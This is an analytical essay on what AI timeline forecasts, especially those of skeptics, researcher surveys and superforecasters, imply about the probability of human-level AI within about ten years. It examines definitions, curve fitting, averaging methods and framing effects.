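# Near-term probabilities of human-level AI implied by skeptics

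## Deciding what is being forecast and who counts as a skeptic

Human-level AI means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, so researchers, forecasters and public commentators estimate dates and probabilities. One who doubts that it is close may say it is probably decades away and, in the same conversation, give it a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

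A skeptic can consistently say that human-level AI is "probably decades away" and give it a one-in-ten chance of arriving soon. "Probably" means only that more than half of the probability is on late dates, and the rest can fall anywhere, including soon. But a listener who notices only the late date will think the speaker has ruled out an early arrival.

### Forecasts as cumulative curves

A forecast can be treated as a curve rather than a single year. For each year *t*, the forecaster assigns a probability F(*t*) that the event will have happened by the end of that year. F never falls over time, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. It can stay below 100%, since the forecaster may think the event might never happen. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. A lower quantile is an earlier year, such as the 10% year, in which F reaches 10%.

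A hypothetical forecaster who answers in December 2026 might have a median of 2055 and a 10% year of 2034, so F(2034) = 0.10 and F(2055) = 0.50. This person expects no human-level AI by 2050 but gives it a one-in-ten chance of arriving within eight years.

The forecaster's short-horizon probability is the one for ten years ahead, at the end of 2036. The two known points show only that it lies between 10% and 50%, so getting a single number requires assuming a shape for the curve. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered, respondents gave three pairs of year and probability for each milestone. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve with a long late tail) to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve through the invented forecaster's two points gives about 14% by the end of 2036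 and does not reach 90% until the late 2090s.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too, including those of people known for predicting early dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, his 10% year is 2027, and his 90% year is after 2050.

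### A ladder of definitions

A probability curve forecasts a specific event, but "human-level AI" can refer to several. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even more ambiguous because the term has no agreed definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute that arose when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

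The bars that forecasters use run roughly from easy to hard. Near the bottom is a bundle of tests built around the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a bundle of this kind for its question about "advanced AI". As Rose Hadshar reports, a single system had to do four things:

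- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it;
- answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise;
- solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

A system could manage all four and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month.

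The next bar is a system that can do most non-physical work within a set cost. The Forecasting Research Institute used this bar in the spring of 2026 in its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. The event that panelists forecast is more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists.

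A higher threshold is the ability to do every task, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". This includes physical work, such as wiring a house, as well as intellectual work, such as writing a contract. The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

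The hardest bar covers every occupation, and the same survey calls it full automation of labor (FAOL). It ranks hardest because people answer as if it were. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every job, or come close. Yet researchers' median for FAOL fell almost seventy years after their median for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

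These definitions are not all easy to rank by difficulty. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses HLMI to mean *human*-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid human on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is easier than beating everyone at everything, but it is hard to rank against the LEAP bar because it uses a weaker human comparator but includes physical tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and tools. A common solution is to specify a percentile of human performance. The Levels of AGI scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it, calls a general system "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th.

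### Why a probability needs its bar

If meeting a hard standard guarantees meeting an easier one, the probability of meeting the hard standard by a given date cannot exceed the probability of meeting the easier one by that date. So if the invented forecaster's 10% by 2034 was for every task, that person must also give at least 10% by 2034 to most non-physical work at comparable cost. A forecast for the easier standard sets only an upper limit on the forecast for the harder one. Two people can therefore both say "10% by 2034" and disagree greatly if they mean different events. For example, someone who gives 10% by 2034 to the Turing-test bundle might give 1% to every task, or 9%.

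Forecasts vary widely depending on which event is being forecast. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question on the first "weakly general" AI (Anthony 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) and another on the first "general" AI. In late October 2025, the site's estimates were October 2027 and June 2033, respectively. The XPT's superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-run forecasting questions, gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. The second estimate is lower despite the later date because the event is harder to achieve.

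People who compile forecasts know that forecasters define human-level AI differently, and they often accept the mismatch. FutureSearch, which tracks how named forecasters change their minds, applies one definition to all of them and admits that for some it is "a bit of a stretch".

Forecasts also differ in which stage of the technology they cover. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by the researchers, separates the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. But Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition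 still reach very different dates.

### The argument that AGI is already here

If the bar for human-level AI is low enough, current systems already meet it and there is nothing left to forecast. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current large language models (LLMs), systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, already have general intelligence. They start from an informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks" that a person can do.

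The argument depends on holding machines to the standard we use for each other. No person is free of error or good at everything, so a machine need not be either. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The evidence is sorted into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes for the University of California. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, covers ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. On this view, frontier models have met the first two tiers, and it is unfair to require the third when hardly any humans would pass.

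That last point is good. The weak spot is the word "almost". Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that the paper defines AGI by what humans can do, but then dismisses critics' demand for tasks that need a body as human-centered bias.

Other critics want a different kind of evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reserve "AGI" for systems that cope reliably with new situations and pursue goals on their own, which they say was the term's original meaning. They cite an experiment on rating news sources. Models often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people held back. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains. They scored GPT-5 at 57%,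 with a major weakness in long-term memory storage. Ord would set the bar "a bit higher" than the *Nature* article does, though he thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI.

These objections concern things a machine might yet learn to do, so a forecaster can estimate when that might happen. Other objections concern whether a machine that behaves intelligently really is intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that good behavior alone cannot show that LLMs are intelligent, because engineers know that they work by statistical prediction of text. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the related point at Daily Nous that a vast look-up table could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Someone who holds this view could consistently expect machines to do every job by 2035 and still deny that they were intelligent, so such doubts have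 no bearing on the probability of HLMI.

A definition of AGI can also be easier to meet for reasons that have little to do with cognition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that AGI has been achieved. According to R&D World, he was defining AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

### Three groups under one label

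"Skeptic" is about as vague as "AGI". Writers use it for people who call themselves doubtful, people whose median forecast is late, and people who think one technical approach will fail.

People called AI skeptics doubt different things. The LEAP report, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), uses the word for people who expect AI to bring "small gains at best" in productivity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the eleven "AI skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, against 20% in the opposing group. But their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the other group's 88%.

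Most surveyed researchers belong in the group with late median forecasts. Grace and colleagues recruited people who had published at leading AI venues, regardless of their views on timelines. A researcher whose median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2047 may well feel like an optimist. Readers of the survey who call that person a skeptic are making their own judgment about what counts as late.

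Critics of one method are the easiest to misread. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that pure scaling, meaning ever larger models trained with more data and computing power, has failed to produce AGI. To get a date out of a claim like that, one has to split the probability in two:

P(human-level AI by *t*) = P(scaling gets there by *t*) + P(scaling does not, but something else does by *t*)

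A critic of scaling has said that scaling is unlikely to produce human-level AI in the near term. That criticism doesn't settle how likely another method is to produce it, and the critic may think a better one is close. The essay by Quattrociocchi and colleagues argues at length against calling present systems AGI but gives no date for AGI, so inferring a low near-term probability from it would be guesswork.

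### A checklist for every figure

Most of these confusions disappear once a figure comes with answers to five questions.

1. Who gave it? A self-described skeptic, a forecaster with a late median and a critic of one method are different witnesses.
2. When did they answer? "Within ten years" ends in 2032 for someone who answered in 2022 and in 2036 for someone who answers now.
3. Which event did they have in mind, and does it mean that machines *could* do the work or that they *are* doing it?
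4. Which date does the probability attach to, and is that date a median or a lower quantile?
5. Did the forecaster state the number, or did someone else infer it from a fitted curve, a bet or a remark?

In the forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one doubter of short timelines cites a survey in which the median expert gives only a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116. The survey, from October 2023, asked AI researchers who had published at leading venues when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, setting adoption aside, so "automating all human jobs" overstates the event. The doubter quotes the year correctly, but it is when an average of many fitted curves reaches 50%, rather than a typical expert's answer. The same averaged curve passes 10% in 2037, fourteen years after the survey.

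## Reading the early end of AI researcher surveys

In the 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037, but they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) the same chance by 2027, which is next year. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2027 date looks like a striking concession from a group whose 50% year for HLMI was 2047.

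The survey can report "10% by 2027" even if hardly any respondents gave that answer, because the date is a point on a curve that analysts built from more than 1,700 sets of answers. How they built the curve matters a great deal at the early end, where a minority confident in early dates can account for most of the probability.

### Who answers and what they see

AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in October, with nearly the same questions as in 2016 and 2022. The team looked for contact details for everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded. Grace and colleagues warn that these people, who were recruited because they publish AI research, know the technology well but may lack general forecasting skill.

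To fit in more questions, the survey randomly assigns each person only some of them, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The HLMI question includes a definition and an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the answers are conditional on that assumption. A researcher who fears that a war will halt AI research for twenty years should exclude that risk, and would give a lower probability if the question allowed for it.

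Respondents give their three pairs of year and probability under one of two framings. Half get the fixed-probabilities framing and estimate how many years it will be until the chance that HLMI has arrived reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing and estimate the chance that HLMI arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw 2023 answers, before any curve-fitting, and found that the two framings produce quite different forecasts. If researchers had settled forecasts, both framings would produce the same ones.

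| Question about HLMI | 15th percentile answer | Median answer | 85th percentile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The median respondent put a 50% chance twenty years away when asked for the year matching a given probability, but did not reach 50% until forty years out when asked for the probability by a given year. The median wait for a 10% chance was five years under one framing and ten under the other.

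The same thing happens with narrower questions. When asked about the job of retail salesperson, respondents who gave a probability for 2043 had a median answer of 50%. Among those who instead named the year for a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years framing has produced later forecasts in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

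The table also shows that the researchers disagree widely. At least 15% of those asked gave HLMI no chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it even odds or better. They don't seem to realize this. When the survey asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI timing, only 10% said "a lot".

### From three numbers to one curve

The analysts fit a gamma curve to each person's answers by adjusting two numbers, its shape and its scale. A researcher who gave the median answer to all three fixed-probabilities questions would say 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close to those answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after about 53.

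The curve also fills in answers that the researcher never gave, including a chance of about 24% at ten years. A second imaginary researcher, who gives the median answers under the fixed-years framing, states a ten-year chance of 10%. The survey assigned framings at random, so the two groups should hold similar views, yet the difference in wording more than doubles the ten-year figure.

Once each respondent has a curve, the analysts average the curves' values for each year. In the 2023 survey, this average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Adamczewski also reports that it reached 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. The average for late 2033, ten years after the survey, was therefore somewhat above 20%. This is the group's short-term probability, and it is more informative than the year the average reached 10% because it is what people usually want to know.

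The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the last two surveys, the 10% year moved only from 2029 to 2027. The early end moved less than the middle mostly because a date that is already close has little room to move. Counted from the time of each survey, both waits fell by roughly two-fifths, from seven years to four for a 10% chance and from 38 years to 24 for a 50% chance.

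It isn't obvious why the forecasts moved. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. The two rounds shared 32 questions about narrower tasks, and the 50% years for those moved earlier by only one year on average. If researchers worked out their HLMI date from their views on particular tasks, the task dates should have moved more when the HLMI date dropped by thirteen years. The small shift suggests that many of them base their HLMI date on a general impression of the field.

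AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it drew more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL are therefore no longer the latest. The 2024 round gives researchers' most recent views, though those answers are already two years old. Adamczewski wrote new analysis code that offers several ways of averaging, and AI Impacts planned to use it for later rounds. A difference between the 2023 and 2024 headline figures therefore shows a change in opinion only if both come from the same method.

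### How a few early answers produce a 10% year

In a hypothetical survey to illustrate the effect of averaging, ten researchers estimate the probability of HLMI by 2027 and by 2070. Two expect it very soon, six expect it around mid-century or a little later, and two doubt it will come in their lifetimes.

| Respondents | Chance by 2027 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Two who expect it soon | 46% each | 100% each |
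| Six in the middle | 1% each | 80% each |
| Two who doubt it | 1% each | 5% each |
| Mean of all ten | 10% | 69% |
| Median of all ten | 1% | 80% |

The ten researchers' mean probability for 2027 is exactly 10%, but two of them account for 92 of the 100 percentage points behind it. "Researchers give a 10% chance by 2027" would therefore report the average correctly but misdescribe the other eight. For 2070 the effect reverses, and the two doubters pull the mean below what most of the group believes.

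Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it in all six milestones he plotted (HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations). How much this matters depends on how lopsided the answers are, which differs a lot between HLMI and FAOL.

The results for FAOL look much like those of the invented survey. Under the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave it a 0% chance within ten years, 2% within twenty and 10% within fifty, while the means were 6%, 12% and 25%. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent said the chance would reach 10% in forty years. The typical researcher therefore put the 10% point between 2063 and 2073, depending on the framing, while the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2037. Quoting 2037 as the typical researcher's estimate makes it at least 25 years too early.

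The distortion is much smaller for HLMI. Under the fixed-years framing, the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The typical researcher's estimate reached 10% in 2033 under that framing and in 2028 under the other, while the averaged curve reached it in 2027. So "10% by 2027" overstates the typical respondent's estimate, but "at least 10% within ten years" is accurate for the median respondent under both framings, though only just under the fixed-years one.

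The mean is still a reasonable way to combine many opinions into one forecast. If you had no idea which respondent to trust and adopted the opinion of one chosen at random, your chance of HLMI by 2027 would be the mean. The two respondents with early forecasts should count toward it, since they might be right. But the mean is a poor measure of what doubters concede, because the people who supply the early probability are mostly not doubters.

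### What other methods do to the early end

Adamczewski also checked the individual gamma fits and found that most are acceptable but some are very poor. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. The fitting method also penalizes a miss of five percentage points equally everywhere, although that is a small error near 50% and a very large one near 0% or 100%. When the curve can't fit all three answers, it tends to fit two and miss the third badly. In the worst cases Adamczewski shows, the missed answer is always the 10% or the 90% one.

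In one example, the respondent's answer and the fitted curve differ by a factor of 13 in the odds at the 10% point. An error of that size turns a stated 10% chance into either 59% or less than 1%. In another, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

Such misfits have little effect on the early end of the average. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through every answer exactly, tried other standard families, and changed how the fit measures error. The averaged curve barely changed in any of these runs, perhaps because most of the individual fits were already acceptable. The choice of the gamma distribution therefore doesn't explain the survey's early dates.

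The choice of average changes the result far more. Besides the mean and the median, Adamczewski considers the geometric mean of odds, which many people recommend for combining probabilities. This method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* forecasters, and converts the result back into a probability. Very low answers affect it much more than they affect the ordinary mean. Two forecasters who say 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls to 1.0%. For the ten invented researchers, the geometric mean of odds gives 2.4% by 2027, where the ordinary mean gave 10%.

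The geometric mean works poorly on the real data because many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in a given year, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Adamczewski therefore capped the extreme answers at various levels and compared the results. Very roughly, the ordinary mean matched a geometric mean that treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. Adamczewski considers those caps extreme, given that the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% years. They are especially a problem for early dates, because a researcher who says 0.5% for the next few years is then treated much like one who says 10%.

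Many respondents answered 0%, but it is hard to believe that all of them had ruled out human-level AI in the near term. An average that gives very low answers less weight may forecast better than one that takes them literally.

Adamczewski's preferred summary uses the median and flexible curves, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reached 20% by 2031, seventeen years earlier. Much of that gap comes from including the FAOL answers, so the switch to a median doesn't explain all of it. Adamczewski rates the median's effect on the numbers as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

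He is much more confident that reports should show the spread of answers. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60%. Researchers hardly share a single view of the early end, and the 10% year shows none of this disagreement.

### Why tasks and occupations give different answers

The largest discrepancy in the survey is between its question about tasks, which measures high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and its question about jobs, which measures full automation of labor (FAOL). Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL within ten years should be at least about as likely as HLMI. But in the fixed-years answers, the mean probability was 6% for FAOL and 18% for HLMI, and the medians were 0% and 10%. The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so a difference between two kinds of researcher can't explain the gap.

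In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% year for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. The FAOL year was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The averaged FAOL curve from 2023 does not reach 80% until 2843. Compared with 2016, the 2023 FAOL forecast has an earlier 50% year but a later 10% year, so an earlier median does not imply that researchers have become more open to an early date.

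Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL answers may account for the chance of wars and collapses. Respondents may think of physical work when they picture occupations but forget it when they picture tasks. They may also take "full automation" to mean that the economy has actually been automated, although the question says to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in a review, where they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

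Another possible explanation is that the preceding questions influence the answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 the most common category was their own, with 91 respondents naming a computing or mathematical job, and the next was the sciences, with 77. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate, and perhaps pictured doing it, would find "every occupation" more demanding than "every task" seems to someone who hasn't pictured a particular job. This would explain the zeros rather well, but the survey was not designed to separate these explanations, and several could be true together.

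If the occupation answers are the more considered ones, researchers think human-level AI is very unlikely in the next ten years. If FAOL respondents were mostly imagining adoption, or a world in which research stalls, the HLMI answers are a better guide to what they think machines will be able to do. We can't tell from the survey which is true, so it isn't fair to quote one figure without the other, but most readers do. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Skeptics who quote only the FAOL date of 2116 are being just as selective.

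### Who did not answer

About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, so their opinions may be unrepresentative. Researchers who expect powerful AI soon might be more likely to respond, for example. AI Impacts replies that this response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment had a 4% response rate.

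The team also tried to attract people who were indifferent to the topic. It offered $50, sent repeated reminders, and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few of them quit out of annoyance at the questions. But about 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any.

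Some groups responded less often than others. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's dates slightly earlier. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate but made up around a tenth of the population surveyed, which limits how much their underrepresentation could affect the results.

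Researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI are the hardest group to allow for. AI Impacts accepts that they are probably more likely to respond, and points out that there can't be many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The survey's median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad stays at 5% when everyone who had given the subject more than a little thought is left out.

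This is a good defense of the extinction figure, because a small group at one end hardly moves a median. The 10% year for HLMI comes from a mean, which such a group affects more. If a tenth of respondents belong to this group and give HLMI a 50% chance within ten years, everyone else must average about 14.8% for the overall mean to be 18.3%. If the group is actually a twentieth of the field, the corrected mean is about 16.5%, so a fairly strong bias of this kind would have moved the ten-year figure by less than two percentage points.

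AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of the answers as a more significant limitation. The typical ten-year chance of HLMI varies between 10% and about 24% depending on whether the survey gives a year and asks for a probability or gives a probability and asks for a year, and it falls to zero when the survey asks about occupations.

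## Reading the superforecasters' estimates of 2022

AI Impacts surveys people who know the technology but may have little skill at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) recruited many skilled forecasters who may know less about the technology. Hadshar reports that 80 of its 169 participants were superforecasters from Good Judgment Project tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. The typical superforecaster gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a weaker set of abilities about a 5% chance by 2035.

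### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for distant questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

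Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The superforecasters therefore made these estimates before most of the public had used a large language model. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked superforecasters about AI again, most recently in 2026.

It isn't clear how well superforecasters' past accuracy predicts their accuracy on questions like these. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The XPT's superforecasters have already been wrong about AI at least once. They expected AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

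### Will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

The XPT avoided defining AGI by appointing a judge. It asked for the probability that Bostrom, who is known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. These are the median answers:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
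| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters' 1% is a median, so it describes the person in the middle, unlike the AI researchers' averaged "10% by 2027", but it doesn't show minority views. One team's written summary includes an argument for 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, while another describes forecasts close to 0% by 2030 and between 15% and 40% by 2050.

Only about a third of the superforecasters answered, and only five AI experts did. The median of five answers is the third-highest, so the experts' 9% by 2030 is one person's estimate. The gap between 1% and 9% is therefore too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

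Using a judge also means that the event being forecast is Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. AGI might exist for some time before he agreed that it did, and one team listed the difficulty of convincing him among its reasons for a low forecast. He might also accept a system as AGI that other people would reject. The question covered no year between 2030 and 2050, so nobody gave a figure for 2032, ten years after the tournament. The typical superforecaster's probability for that year must lie between 1% and 20.5%, presumably near the bottom of that range.

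### Getting 5% by 2035 from a range of dates

The XPT's other main timeline question was about when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass the four-part bundle of tests, from the Turing test to *Montezuma's Revenge*. Participants gave the years by which they thought the chance of its arrival would reach 5%, 50% and 95%.

The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The experts expected the system sooner, with medians of 2029, 2046 and 2097, and the nine AI experts who answered gave almost the same dates.

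Hadshar presents the superforecasters' answers as a median of 2060 with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, so it implies a 5% chance of arrival by about 2035, without any curve fitting. Half the superforecasters had a 5% year of 2035 or earlier, so they gave at least a 5% chance by 2035. The other half gave less, so the median probability for 2035 was about 5%. The same reasoning gives the experts about 5% by 2029.

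The 5% may understate how likely superforecasters thought these abilities were, because the question also required someone to train the system, test it on all four criteria and make the result public. One team doubted that any developer would aim for exactly this combination, and thought that winning an old Atari game "might not be top priority". A forecaster could therefore expect a capable system by 2033 but give a later date because they expected nobody to run the test by then.

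On the other hand, the bundle requires far less than human-level AI, so anyone who gave it a 5% chance by 2035 should give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at most 5% by then, unless they lowered their estimate for the bundle because nobody might run the test.

Other forecasters of the time were much less doubtful. On the day the XPT closed, Metaculus put a 50% chance on its weaker version of AGI by 2028 and on its stronger version by 2040. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong competitive record, gave a 31% chance that by 2030 a system could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with experts to consult. Samotsvety had the advantage of having seen ChatGPT, and the definitions differ, but these differences probably don't explain all of the gap between 1% and 31%. The XPT's superforecasters also knew that others expected AGI sooner. One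 team thought the "advanced AI" question was easier than the Metaculus question on AGI, which then had a median of 2043, but still preferred a later date because it thought the Metaculus crowd underestimated the difficulty of building one system that could do several different things.

### Why the same people gave AGI 13% by 2070

The organizers surveyed the participants again after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The median was 25% for all experts and 20% for AI experts.

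These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' Bostrom forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives 42% for 2070, and the median superforecaster had expected the four-part "advanced AI" system by 2060. The release of ChatGPT during the survey period makes the inconsistency more surprising, because it should have raised forecasts if it affected them at all.

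The definition is the most obvious possible explanation for the gap, since the follow-up survey required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or something equally transformative. A superforecaster could expect Bostrom to recognize AGI by 2070 and still doubt that robots would replace plumbers at a competitive price. For the definition to explain the whole gap, superforecasters would have to believe that if Bostrom had affirmed AGI by 2070, there would be only about a 30% chance that AI had also met the survey's definition.

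That seems low, but it fits the other answers. The survey also asked about transformative AI, which the organizers defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Superforecasters gave this only a 3.8% chance by 2070. The AI experts also gave a lower forecast on the survey's AGI question (20% by 2070) than on the Bostrom question (46% by 2050). Since both groups gave much lower answers, the cause is probably the question rather than something peculiar to superforecasters.

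Incentives could also matter. The tournament rewarded careful work and the survey didn't, and people answered the survey without discussing it in teams. Both included a question on whether world output would rise by more than 15% in any year by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, which suggests that they did not become careless once the rewards stopped. This is only a partial test, because a forecast that close to zero has little room to fall.

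The third possibility is that different people answered the survey and the Bostrom question. The survey had 78 superforecasters, more than twice as many as answered the Bostrom question. Hadshar recalculated the Bostrom medians using only people who also took the survey and got 1%, 21% and 74.9%, almost the same as the original figures. So the high tournament forecasts did not come from people who then skipped the survey.

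The low survey forecasts might still have come from people who had skipped the Bostrom question. At least 47 of the 78 hadn't answered it, and 40 low answers would be enough to produce a median of 13%. Answers to the repeated growth question count against this explanation. Only 34 of the surveyed superforecasters had answered that question in the tournament, yet the median hardly changed when all 78 answered it in the survey. People who skipped tournament questions about AI don't seem to have been much more doubtful than those who answered them, at least about growth.

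The definition therefore probably explains most of the clash, though the change of respondents may also have contributed. The probability of AGI by any earlier date can't exceed the 13% given for 2070, so under this definition the typical superforecaster gave AGI at most a 13% chance within ten years, and surely much less.

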